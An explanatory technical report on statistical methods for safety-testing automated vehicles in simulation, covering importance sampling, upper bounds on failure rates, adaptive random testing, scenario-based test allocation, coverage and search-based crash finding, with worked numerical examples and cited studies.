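
A single campaign's estimate can still be far off if the weights vary widely. The ideal *q(x)* is *p(x)/P* inside the failure region and zero outside it, which is the distribution of ordinary traffic given that the vehicle fails. Every run would then be a failure with a weight of exactly *P*, so a single run would be enough to determine *P*. Testers would already need to know *P* and the failure region to construct this distribution, but they can try to approximate it.

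One approximation keeps the shape of the operational distribution and moves its mean to the dominating point. For a standard normal parameter with failures above *c*, sampling around *c* gives the weight

*w(x)* = *e*^(−*cx* + *c*²/2).

About half of the runs fail. A failing run's weight is largest at the boundary, where it equals *e*^(−*c*²/2), and decreases beyond it, so no single run can dominate the average. With several normal parameters, the condition that defines a dominating point has the same effect, because no failure beyond the plane through that point has a larger weight than the point itself.

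For a boundary at 4.24, the choice of mean makes an enormous difference:

| Mean of the sampling distribution | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 in 91,000 | 9 million |
| 2 | 1.2% | 9,500 |
| 4.24 | 50% | 480 |
| 6 | 96% | 2,200 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 470,000 |
| 10 | practically all | 5.5 billion |

Sampling around the dominating point takes 480 runs, compared with 9 million for plain sampling, and the advantage grows as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, it takes about 640 runs, while plain sampling takes 10 billion.

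The last row shows why a high share of failures is a poor goal. Most of *P* comes from failures just past the boundary. A tester who samples around 10 almost never draws one of these, and when it happens, the sample's weight is close to 2,000. Arief and colleagues warn that hitting the failure region more often does not necessarily give a better estimate than plain sampling.

### Reaching the failure region in stages

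With a black-box vehicle, testers do not know where the dominating points are. Two general-purpose methods approach the failure region in steps, using a criticality measure to find the safe runs that came closest to failing.

In the cross-entropy method, the tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current member of the family and run them.
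2. Set a new criticality level, for example one that a tenth of the runs exceed.
3. Choose the member of the family that is closest to the ideal distribution for exceeding this level.

"Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Among normal distributions with a fixed spread, the closest has a mean equal to the weighted average of the scenarios above the level. The rounds end when the level reaches actual failure, and the tester uses the final distribution for importance sampling.

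The top tenth of the first round lies above 1.28 and averages 1.75, so the second round samples around 1.75. Its top tenth lies above 3.04 and has a weighted average of 3.32, so the third round samples around 3.32. With the failure boundary at 4.24, 18% of the runs in the third round fail, and the mean moves to 4.46. Three rounds of 1,000 runs would thus be enough to find a good sampling distribution, while plain sampling would need about 91,000 runs to find one failure.

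Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks *P* into a product of larger probabilities. In the same example, the tester could set levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.24. About one ordinary scenario in ten exceeds the first level, about one in ten of those exceeds the second, and so on. The product of the five shares is *P*.

To generate more scenarios above a given level, the tester copies the ones that exceeded it and changes each copy slightly at random. The tester then accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the copies above the level and distributed according to their real-world probability. If the runs at each level were independent, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 22,000 runs in total. The real number is higher because copies resemble their originals, so the runs are not independent.

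Both methods can miss a failure region. A single normal distribution cannot cover two separate failure regions well, so the cross-entropy method may settle on one of them. In splitting, the copies may never cross the safe region between the two. A miss is more likely when the safety margin stays large until the defect takes effect. In the earlier example of sensors that respond late to cars less than 5 m ahead, a cut-in at 2 m/s leaves about 4 m to spare when the gap is 5.5 m, but ends in a crash when the gap is 4 m. A search that keeps only the closest calls could discard the slow cut-ins before reaching the defect. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that splitting remains efficient once the copying step is included.

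### A missed failure region

If sampling misses a failure region, the estimated failure probability is too low, and the usual error calculation does not reveal the error. Arief and colleagues proved this for a standard normal parameter that causes a failure above *γ* or below −*kγ*, where *k* is between 0 and 3, when the tester samples only around *γ*. The true relative error grows exponentially with *γ*. But if the number of runs grows only as a power of *γ*, the estimate approaches, with high probability, the chance of exceeding *γ* alone, and the relative error calculated from the runs stays small.

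For example, the parameter could be the error in the vehicle's estimate of the gap ahead. If the error is above 4, the vehicle greatly overestimates the gap and hits the car in front. If the error is below −3.6, the vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it.

| Failure | True probability | Typical estimate when sampling only around 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 |
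| Below −3.6 | 15.9 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Either | 19.1 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 |

With 10,000 runs around 4, the calculated relative error is about 2%. The tester would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 3.3 in 100,000, but the true rate is six times higher.

The estimate is still unbiased. A run below −3.6 occurs once in about 68 trillion draws from this distribution, but its weight is at least 5 billion, so averaged over enough campaigns, these runs would make up the missing 15.9 in 100,000. In any campaign a tester could carry out, they will almost certainly not occur. A tester who knows about both regions can fix this by sampling half of the runs around 4 and half around −3.6. About 630 runs then give a relative error of 10%.

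Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, found that a poorly chosen sampler finds no failures when it has too few runs, and with somewhat more it estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the true one. For averages of *n* random quantities, they found that the necessary number of runs is about *e*^(*nD*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampling distribution from the ideal one. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a convergence test based on the estimated variance is very likely to be passed within a number of runs that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on the problem. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

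However, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that missing the less important dominating points may do no harm at realistic numbers of runs. If the second region in the example began at −5 instead of −3.6, it would contain less than 1% of all failures, and sampling only around 4 would give an estimate less than 1% too low. Variance is a poor measure of how well this sampler works, because runs that never occur in practice make its theoretical variance billions of times that of plain sampling.

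For light-tailed problems, Bai and colleagues proved that sampling around only the most probable failure is enough in the limit of very rare failures, provided the number of runs does not grow exponentially. This helps when there are many parameters and finding all the dominating points would take too long. But the tester must have found the most probable failure, which is at −3.6 in the gap-estimate example. The limiting result can also be inaccurate at realistic failure rates. If the failure regions are above 4 and below −4.1, the second region's dominating point is less probable than the first's, but the second region still contains about 40% of the failures. Bai and colleagues consider it safer to include every dominating point where feasible.

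### An upper bound from monotonicity

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), is designed to give a reliable upper bound on *P* instead of an exact estimate. It relies on orthogonal monotonicity, which requires that a more extreme value never turn a failure into a pass.

Suppose the vehicle fails above 4.24, but the tester knows only that it passed a test at 4.0. Under monotonicity, everything below 4.0 is safe, so *P* is at most the probability of a value above 4.0. That probability is 3.2 in 100,000, nearly three times the true value of *P*. A pass at 4.2 would lower this upper bound to 1.3 in 100,000. A known failure gives a lower bound, because every more extreme value must also cause a failure.

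With several parameters, each pass certifies a box that contains all the less extreme scenarios. The union of these boxes is safe, and everything outside it forms an outer approximation of the failure region, which contains every real failure and some safe scenarios as well. The method has two stages:

1. The tester runs scenarios from any suitable method, such as cross-entropy, and trains a neural network to separate failures from passes. The tester then lowers the network's threshold for predicting a failure until every scenario it classifies as safe lies inside the certified boxes.
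2. An optimiser finds the most probable point in the outer approximation, sets aside everything beyond the plane through that point, and repeats the search on what remains until nothing is left. The tester then samples around all of these points in equal shares and estimates the probability of the outer approximation by importance sampling.

The second stage needs no further driving simulations, because the network classifies each sampled scenario as a failure or non-failure. If the assumptions hold, there is only a small, chosen probability that the result falls below *P* by more than a chosen margin.

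The boxes alone would also give a valid outer approximation, but its boundary is a staircase with a dominating point at almost every step. In a test with 15 parameters, the staircase had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network's smoother boundary.

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on four problems. In one with two parameters and two dominating points, the failure probability was as low as 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low. Its relative error, defined as the variance divided by the squared mean, was mostly below 5%, so a tester would have had no reason for concern. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A cross-entropy version with two normal distributions did well, and Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value, even though its first stage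 used runs from the single-normal version, which had missed a region.

In the second problem, failure meant leaving a five-dimensional ball, which makes every point on the surface a dominating point. Cross-entropy underestimated the failure probability even with 75 normal distributions, while Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds. In the third problem, a ten-step random walk, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

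The fourth problem was a driving simulation in which an automated vehicle followed a human driver for 60 seconds. The human changed acceleration at random every 4 seconds, which gave 15 parameters. The Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula for keeping a safe distance, controlled the automated vehicle. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs produced no crash. The true crash probability was unknown, so the experiment could not show directly that the bounds were correct. Arief and colleagues inferred that the estimates from splitting and single-normal cross-entropy were too low, because two other methods gave higher estimates and were themselves expected to err only on the low side.

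The monotonicity assumption suits this case. In the settings they describe, the automated vehicle's maximum braking was only 2 to 4 m/s², and in the crash they show in detail, the car ahead slowed down faster than the follower could. To check the assumption, they plotted crashes for pairs of parameters from the first five of the 15 and found monotone patterns. The assumption fails for the merging vehicle described earlier, which passes at 40 m but crashes between 50 and 60 m. Under monotonicity, the pass at 40 m would imply that those distances are safe, so the supposed upper bound would leave out all the failures.

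Evidence from realistic driving software is also scarce. According to Warner and colleagues, before their 2026 tests on a commercial truck system, researchers had demonstrated learning-based importance sampling only on simple planners such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Commercial planners are more robust, so their failures are rarer and harder to sample.

Even when monotonicity holds, the bound can be much too high if the first-stage tests are far from the failure boundary. For the staircase version, Arief and colleagues proved a limit on how much of the safe region the outer approximation can include. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit shrinks as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of tests and *d* is the number of parameters. Halving it takes four times as many tests with two parameters, but about 33,000 times as many with 15. This is a worst case, and the network often did much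 better in the experiments. The search for dominating points also requires light-tailed distributions.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that does not require monotonicity or a complete list of dominating points. The bound holds for any fixed number of runs, not only in the limit of many runs or very rare failures.

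In a defensive mixture, the tester draws a share *α* of the scenarios from a distribution that favours suspected failures and the rest from the operational distribution. The mixture's density is at least (1 − *α*)·*p(x)* everywhere, so no weight can exceed *W* = 1/(1 − *α*). If half of the runs come from the operational distribution, no failure can have a weight above 2, whereas a failure below −3.6 had a weight of at least 5 billion in the earlier example.

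With the weights limited in this way, an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true value, gives

*P* ≤ *m* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1))

with probability at least 1 − *β*. Here *N* is the number of runs, *m* is the importance-sampling estimate and *V* is the variance of the weighted results.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated cruise-control system that must brake for a car ahead. They started from a set of situations that would be safe with braking of 8 m/s², then reduced the real braking to 3 m/s², which caused collisions in 0.845% of them. The gap between their bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for plain sampling with a standard binomial bound.

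The gain was smaller for a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The true failure probability was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The model of the failure region did not cover all the failures, but the guarantee holds even when the model is incomplete.

Failures in these tests were about a thousand times as common as in the example with a boundary at 4.24. When failures are rarer, the last term of the bound can push it far above the true rate. In the earlier example, the vehicle fails above 4 or below −3.6, and half of the runs are around 4 and half come from ordinary traffic. After 10,000 runs, there is a 45% chance that the tester has seen no failure below −3.6. In that case the 95% bound is about 176 in 100,000. It is valid, unlike the seemingly precise estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, but it is about nine times the true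 rate of 19.1. After a million runs, the bound would typically be about 26 in 100,000.

Since *W* is never less than 1, the last term alone is at least about 8.6/*N* at 95% confidence. A tester therefore needs at least 8.6/*P* runs to certify a failure probability below *P*, however well the sampling distribution matches the failures. Plain sampling needs about 3/*P* runs if none of them fails, which is Kalra and Paddock's formula. For their death rate, with one run per mile, the 2026 bound would require at least 790 million simulated miles, nearly three times their 275 million.

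## Theory: when chosen tests beat tests drawn from ordinary traffic

Certifying a low failure rate takes many runs, however well the tester chooses them. Finding a failure can take far fewer runs, depending on what the tester knows about where failures lie.

Suppose the tester doesn't know where the failures lie and draws each test uniformly from the parameter ranges. If the failure region occupies a share *θ* of the parameter space, each test hits it with probability *θ*, so random testing takes 1/*θ* tests on average to produce the first failure. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, proposed comparing test methods by this average, because testers usually stop at the first failure and start debugging.

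The share *θ* depends on the ranges the tester chose, not on traffic. In the cut-in example, with gaps up to 100 m and closing speeds up to 20 m/s, the failure region covers 16% of the chart, so uniform sampling produces a crash about every six tests. Extending the range of gaps to 200 m halves *θ* and doubles the average number of tests per crash. Many of these crashes would involve combinations that drivers hardly ever produce, such as a 10 m gap with a closing speed of 20 m/s, so the same region could have a probability of 1 in 100,000 in ordinary traffic.

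### Spreading tests evenly

Adaptive random testing spreads tests out, because a new test close to one that passed will probably pass too. In the version Chen, Leung and Mak tried, the tester draws ten candidates at random, runs the one whose nearest earlier test is farthest away, and discards the other nine.

The three cut-ins in the earlier example had gaps of 30, 20 and 12 m and closing speeds of 3, 5 and 8 m/s. One candidate for the next test has a gap of 14 m and a closing speed of 7 m/s, and another has 4 m and 2 m/s. If the ranges are 40 m and 10 m/s and both parameters count equally, the distance to the nearest earlier test is 0.11 for the first candidate and 0.50 for the second. The tester would run the second, the slow cut-in at 4 m, which exposed the late sensors.

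Chen, Leung and Mak compared the method with random testing on 12 short numerical programs to which they had added errors. Adaptive random testing needed fewer tests on average in all 12, with reductions of 1% to 52%. The reduction was at least a third in nine programs. In one of these, the average number of tests fell from 1,381 to 799. For two programs, the difference was within the statistical error, even with 3,000 repetitions per program. Such comparisons need large samples because the number of tests before the first failure varies widely between attempts, as Merkel's doctoral thesis, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing* (2005), points out.

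### Why spreading can only halve the effort

Later methods spread tests in other ways, but none did much better. Chen and Merkel explained why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing: the ART of Test Case Diversity*, set out the assumptions behind the bound:

- The failures form a single contiguous region, and the tester knows its size, shape and orientation.
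- The tester has no information about its location and treats every possible location as equally likely.
- The comparison is with uniform random testing with replacement, which may repeat a test, at the same failure rate.
- The measure is the average number of tests up to the first failure.

Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to run a regular grid of tests in any order. On average, it needs at least half as many tests as random testing. Chen and Merkel also proved this result for several contiguous regions.

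Suppose there is one parameter, and the failure region covers a thousandth of its range. Each test rules out at most a thousandth of the region's possible locations, so the chance of having found it after *i* tests is at most *i*/1,000. A grid of 1,000 evenly spaced tests reaches this limit. One of its tests lands in the region, and it is equally likely to be any of them, so the grid finds the region after 500.5 tests on average. Random testing takes 1,000 on average because its tests often recheck locations that earlier ones ruled out.

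Adaptive random testing often saves 30 to 50% even though it uses less information than the bound allows, so spreading tests better can add little. The one program with a saving of 52% need not contradict the bound, because the bound is an average over all possible locations and a particular failure region may lie where the method places more tests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* reports that some versions favour the edges of the parameter space.

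To gain more than a factor of two, testers need information about where failures lie, such as a criticality measure that shows which safe runs came close to a crash. Sampling around a dominating point depends on such information and can gain far more.

Even the factor of two appears only when the number of tests approaches 1/*θ*. For a region that covers a thousandth of the space, 100 tests on the ideal grid find it with probability 10%, compared with 9.5% for random tests. With 1,000 tests, the probabilities are 100% and 63%. This fits the results in *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?*, for which Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors. For small test sets of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

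Arcuri and Briand objected mainly to the time it takes to calculate distances. On simple programs, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. This objection is much weaker for driving simulations. Choosing each of 10,000 tests from ten candidates requires about 500 million distance calculations. A computer can do these in minutes, while running the tests at a minute each takes a week.

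The number of parameters is a more serious concern. The survey reports that as parameters are added, some versions spread tests less evenly than random testing does, and that solutions so far only reduce the problem. Of 73 studies that tested the method on simulated failure regions, 96% used two parameters, and no specific number above four was used in more than four studies. The lane change described earlier has seven. Developers of driving tests still use the method. For example, the test generator in *From Particles to Perils* (2026) applies it to the starting conditions of simulated drives, including the automated vehicle's route and the positions of other road users.

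### Dividing tests among logical scenarios

Testers usually sort driving situations into logical scenarios, such as cut-ins and merges, and run some tests in each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) asks when this approach makes a vehicle safer than running the same number of tests drawn from the operational distribution. It adapts a model from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), which measures a test method by how often the software still fails after testers fix the faults they found.

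Here *P* is again the failure probability, which Zhao and colleagues call the probability of failure per scenario. If *n* logical scenarios divide up the ODD without overlap, and scenario *i* has a share *wᵢ* of traffic and a failure probability *Pᵢ*, then

*P* = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *wₙPₙ*.

Suppose all failures come from one region. If a test hits it, the testers notice the failure and repair it completely without causing new ones, so the failure probability becomes zero. Otherwise it remains *P*. After *t* tests drawn from ordinary traffic, the expected failure probability is

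*P*·(1 − *P*)^*t*.

If the tester instead runs *tᵢ* tests in each logical scenario *i*, and each of them has a chance *dᵢ* of revealing the failure, it is

*P*·(1 − *d*₁)^(*t*₁)·(1 − *d*₂)^(*t*₂)·…·(1 − *dₙ*)^(*tₙ*).

Zhao and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, a perception fault shows up equally often in every logical scenario, so every *dᵢ* has the same value *d*. Chosen tests are then better if *d* is greater than *P*, that is, if they trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

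In the other case, the failure region lies within a single logical scenario *k*. If tests within that scenario follow ordinary traffic, each has a chance *dₖ* = *P*/*wₖ* of failing. Equal division assigns *t*/*n* tests to the scenario, so the expected failure probability is

*P*·(1 − *P*/*wₖ*)^(*t*/*n*).

Sampling from ordinary traffic runs about *wₖ·t* tests in scenario *k*. The method that runs more tests in that scenario is better, so dividing the tests equally among the *n* scenarios is better if the scenario's share of traffic, *wₖ*, is below 1/*n*.

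With 10,000 tests, 20 logical scenarios and a failure region of probability 1 in 100,000, the outcome depends heavily on that share:

| Scenario's share of traffic | Its tests under ordinary sampling | Its tests under equal division | Chance that one of these tests fails | Region found by ordinary sampling | Region found by equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
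| 1% | 100 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Ordinary sampling has the same chance of finding a failure in every row because only *P* affects that chance. Equal division does very well if failures occur in rare kinds of situation, but it does not help if they occur at rare values within a common kind. For example, the last row could describe a cut-in that goes wrong once in 50,000 times. This is a tail failure, yet equal division is only about a tenth as likely as ordinary sampling to find it.

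The tester can do better by searching within the common scenario. To match ordinary sampling, the search only has to make failures ten times as frequent as in ordinary cut-ins, and the importance-sampling examples far exceeded that. Splitting the common scenario into finer ones, such as short gaps on wet roads, could have a similar effect.

A tester who cannot tell which row applies could draw half of the tests from ordinary traffic and divide the rest equally among the scenarios. The chance of finding the region would then be 92% in the first row and 5% in the last. Dividing the tests in proportion to each scenario's share of traffic never does worse than ordinary sampling, but it barely does better in this example, where the chance in the first row is 9.6%.

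The comparison assumes that all tests take the same time. If chosen tests take longer, Frankl and colleagues' condition for small probabilities is that chosen tests do better when *d* times the number of chosen tests that fit in the available time exceeds *P* times the number of ordinary tests that fit. A method that doubles the chance of a hit gains nothing if choosing a test takes as long as running it. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* derives a similar limit for software in general, a time per chosen test above which random testing is more efficient than even the most effective systematic method.

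### More faults found, but little less risk

A real vehicle is likely to have several failure regions. If region *j* has probability *Pⱼ* in traffic and each test finds it with probability *dⱼ*, the expected failure probability after *t* tests and repairs is the sum of the terms *Pⱼ*·(1 − *dⱼ*)^*t*. A region with a tiny *Pⱼ* adds almost nothing to this sum, so finding and repairing it barely lowers the expected failure probability.

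Suppose a vehicle has one failure region with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 50 regions with a probability of 1 in 100 million each. A tester who finds and repairs all 50 small regions reduces the total failure probability by about 5%, while a tester who finds and repairs only the large region reduces it by about 95%. Frankl and colleagues call the first tester's situation the "debugger's nightmare".

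They also show that which method is better can change during a test campaign. In one of their examples, chosen tests easily find a failure region of probability 1 in 1,000 but almost never find 19 others of 1 in 10,000 each. After 400 tests, chosen tests leave an expected failure probability of 2.26 in 1,000, compared with 2.50 in 1,000 for ordinary sampling. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, ordinary sampling leaves 0.7 in 1,000 and chosen tests leave 1.9. The tester cannot tell when to switch, because that depends on the failure regions not yet found.

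Evidence from software in use suggests that faults do differ this much. Zhao and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fenton and Neil (1999) add in *Software metrics* that a small proportion of those faults caused most of the failures in operation. In two releases of a commercial system that Fenton had studied with a colleague, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in use. This may be because developers had tested those modules most thoroughly. A long list of failures found in testing may therefore reflect how much testing was done rather than how unsafe the product is.

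However, a 5,000-year bug is not negligible in a vehicle. At the 25 mph that Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, 5,000 years of continuous driving is about 1.1 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 12 deaths. If every failure killed one person, a dozen such bugs would give the vehicle about the same death rate as human drivers. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure and ignore the consequences, which matter a great deal in driving.

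### Coverage and when to stop

Many testers use coverage to decide when they have done enough. They divide each parameter's range into intervals and aim to run at least one test in every combination of intervals. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Combinations with 3 intervals each | Combinations with 10 intervals each | Time for the 10-interval grid at a minute per test |
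|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 | under 2 hours |
| 7 | 2,187 | 10 million | 19 years |
| 15 | 14 million | 10¹⁵ | 1.9 billion years |

Coarser intervals require fewer tests but can hide failures. The merging vehicle described earlier passed at distances of 20, 40 and 70 m. With 25 m intervals, those tests cover every interval up to 75 m, yet the vehicle crashes between 50 and 60 m. Zhao and colleagues argue that such divisions of a continuous range are arbitrary, and that full coverage gives no estimate of the remaining risk because it shows only which intervals contain a test. A vehicle can pass one test in an interval and still fail across most of it, and coverage doesn't measure how often traffic enters that interval.

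Code coverage has a similar weakness. As random testing goes on, new tests reach less and less new code, until more tests are hardly worthwhile. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculate an upper bound on the number of tests needed to reach that point. They record which statements each test executes, then apply a result about how many examples a learning algorithm needs. A tester can calculate the bound before running any tests. The team checked it on 7,198 units of Java code and on an automated driver in the CARLA simulator.

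The bound concerns the code that tests can reach, not the failures in that code. A vehicle's software may execute the same statements for a cut-in at 12 m as for one at 4 m, but fail only at 4 m. Walkinshaw and colleagues themselves cite studies that found a fairly weak correlation between code coverage and how well tests expose faults.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. When tests are drawn from ordinary traffic, the number needed can be calculated from that risk limit. A limit of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence requires about 300,000 tests without a failure.

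### Getting a rate from chosen tests

Supporters of chosen tests can reply that these tests are meant to find faults, not to measure risk. Frankl and colleagues partly agree. When failures are extremely rare, sampling from ordinary traffic will almost never produce one, so choosing tests is the only way left to improve the system. But the tester may still find only trivial failures, and finding none would not show that the system is extremely reliable.

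Chosen tests can also yield a rate if the tester weights the results by the operational distribution. Suppose equal division assigns 500 tests to a logical scenario that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and five of them fail. The failure probability within the scenario is about 1 in 100. Multiplied by the scenario's share of traffic, this contributes about 1 in 100,000 to *P*. If the tester favoured dangerous cases within the scenario, importance-sampling weights can correct for that too, as long as the tester knows or can approximate the sampling density.

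The uncertainty then comes mostly from the common scenarios. If a scenario that makes up 50% of traffic passes all of its 500 tests, its failure probability could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. It could therefore contribute as much as 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, 300 times the contribution from the rare scenario. Lowering the limit on this contribution to 1 in 100,000 would take about 150,000 tests in the common scenario alone. An allocation that almost guarantees finding the failure in the rare scenario can thus leave the overall failure rate very uncertain.

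The weights also have to be accurate. Zhao and colleagues note that the operational distribution changes over time, for example with new roads and roadworks. If the rare scenario's share of traffic rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, its contribution to *P* would double with no change in the vehicle or the test results.

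## Simulation experiments that search for the worst outcome

Search methods choose most new tests near the worst results so far. In two experiments from 2025, such searches made the tested vehicle crash 1.3 times as often as random tests did in one experiment and five times as often in the other. However, many of the crashes they find are nearly identical, and some would have happened to any driver.

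### Turning a criticality measure into an objective

The cost function that a search minimises, also called the objective, is usually the smallest value that a criticality measure reached during the run. In the cut-in example, it could be the distance left between the cars:

*f(g, v)* = *g − v·t − v²/(2a)*, or 0 if they crash.

The measure a search minimises determines which cut-ins it pursues. A cut-in at 6 m and 3 m/s leaves 3.8 m between the cars, and one at 14 m and 8 m/s leaves 4.7 m. A search that minimises distance would continue from the slow cut-in, although a crash there would do little damage. The smallest time to collision is 1.5 s in the slow cut-in and 1.25 s in the fast one, so a search that minimises it would continue from the fast cut-in.

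A search can also improve its objective score without finding a more dangerous situation. For example, it could shorten the average distance between cars by adding more of them. Li and colleagues point out that dense traffic may also move slowly, which reduces the danger.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of scenarios, called the population, and improves it over many rounds, or generations. Suppose the population consists of four cut-ins:

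| Cut-in | Gap | Closing speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 3 m/s | 27.8 m |
| B | 20 m | 5 m/s | 15.4 m |
| C | 25 m | 11 m/s | 9.4 m |
| D | 12 m | 8 m/s | 2.7 m |

Each generation has three steps:

1. Selection keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores, here C and D.
2. Crossover swaps parameter values between them, which gives a cut-in at 12 m and 11 m/s and another at 25 m and 8 m/s.
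3. Mutation changes some values at random, for example D's gap from 12 m to 10 m.

The cut-in at 12 m and 11 m/s needs a gap of 15.6 m, so it ends in a crash. Crossover produced this test by combining D's short gap with C's high speed, which works because each of them makes a cut-in more dangerous. It would not help with the merging vehicle described earlier, where the tests at 40 m and 70 m pass but those between 50 and 60 m end in a crash. Swapping values between the two passing tests can only give 40 m or 70 m, so the search would depend on a chance mutation to find the crash.

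*CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) ran a genetic algorithm in the open-source simulator CARLA. It used six scenarios, each with seven parameters, in which two cars meet at an intersection. A crash scored 10 points, and three measures of closeness could each add at most 4. A population of 100 evolved over 30 generations in each scenario, for 18,000 runs in total. These produced 3,249 crashes, compared with 2,482 in 18,000 random runs.

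The genetic algorithm caused 10% more crashes than random testing in the first 20 generations and 75% more in the last ten. Random tests already crashed in about one run in seven, so the search had less room for improvement than it would have with a more competent vehicle. The seven parameters also included the tested car's own speed and braking strength, so the search could cause a crash by giving that car weak brakes, which would not show how it handles difficult traffic.

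Search can yield larger gains over random testing when random tests cause fewer crashes. Shimanuki and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kluck and others in which the tested vehicle crashed in 30.7% of runs using a genetic algorithm, compared with 3.7% of random tests.

### Simulated annealing

Shimanuki and colleagues also found that their algorithm tended to get stuck at local optima. A local optimum is a scenario that looks more dangerous than similar scenarios, even though a more dangerous one, or a different kind of failure, exists elsewhere.

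Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a safer scenario. It changes one scenario at a time. If the change lowers the objective, the search continues from the new scenario. If the change raises the objective by *Δ*, the search still continues from there with probability

*e^(−Δ/T)*.

The "temperature" *T* starts high and falls during the search, so the method explores at first and exploits later.

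Suppose the search has found the crash at 11 m and 9 m/s, where the objective is 0. A random change then produces a cut-in at 5.5 m and 2 m/s, where the objective is 4.2 m. The search has a 43% chance of accepting this change if *T* is 5 m, but only a 1.5% chance if *T* is 1 m. From the new cut-in, a small step to a 4 m gap would expose the late sensors described earlier.

In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used a version of simulated annealing to test Apollo, Baidu's driving system. In the test scenario, Apollo follows a car that slows down on a straight, dry road in daylight. The four parameters are the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the leading car's deceleration. Zhou took the parameter ranges from reconstructed crashes, divided them into a grid of 60,480 scenarios and searched for the smallest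 time to collision.

Each method could run up to 11,000 tests. Crashes occurred in 23.0% of the tests chosen by annealing, 13.5% of those chosen by a genetic algorithm and 4.4% of those chosen at random. The ranges came from crashes, so these figures are not crash rates for ordinary traffic.

Zhou reports that annealing covered 96.8% of crash scenarios, but this is a share of the crashes that the four methods in the comparison found between them. The random results suggest that about 2,640 of the 60,480 scenarios lead to a crash. By Zhou's figures, the four methods together found about 1,920 of these and annealing found about 1,860, or 70% of the estimated total. (The published percentages agree with one another only if annealing ran about 8,100 distinct tests, not 11,000.)

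### Restarting from near misses

A long drive can contain a near miss that lasts only a few seconds. Changing the drive from its start may remove the near miss altogether, and running it again in full wastes simulator time. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, avoid both problems with a tool called Foresee, which restarts the simulation just before the near miss:

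1. Foresee records the positions and speeds of all road users during a drive without a crash.
2. It looks for moments when another road user came close and either crossed the vehicle's path or would have come within 2 m after a small change in the vehicle's speed or turning. It ranks these moments by risk.
3. It restarts the simulation 3 or 5 seconds before each of the highest-ranked moments.
4. It swaps the nearest road user for a similar one, such as a different model of car, or gives it a random steering angle. It runs four such variants of each near miss.

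Naziri and Stocco tested two learned driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in CARLA on 103 and 111 routes, respectively, that the systems had completed without a failure. The main experiments used 34,416 short simulations, including those for the comparison methods, and found more than 609 failures. Foresee, which restarted 10-second simulations around up to four near misses per route, caused an average of 94 crashes with InterFuser and 28 with TransFuser. Restarting at random points on the route caused 33 and 21.

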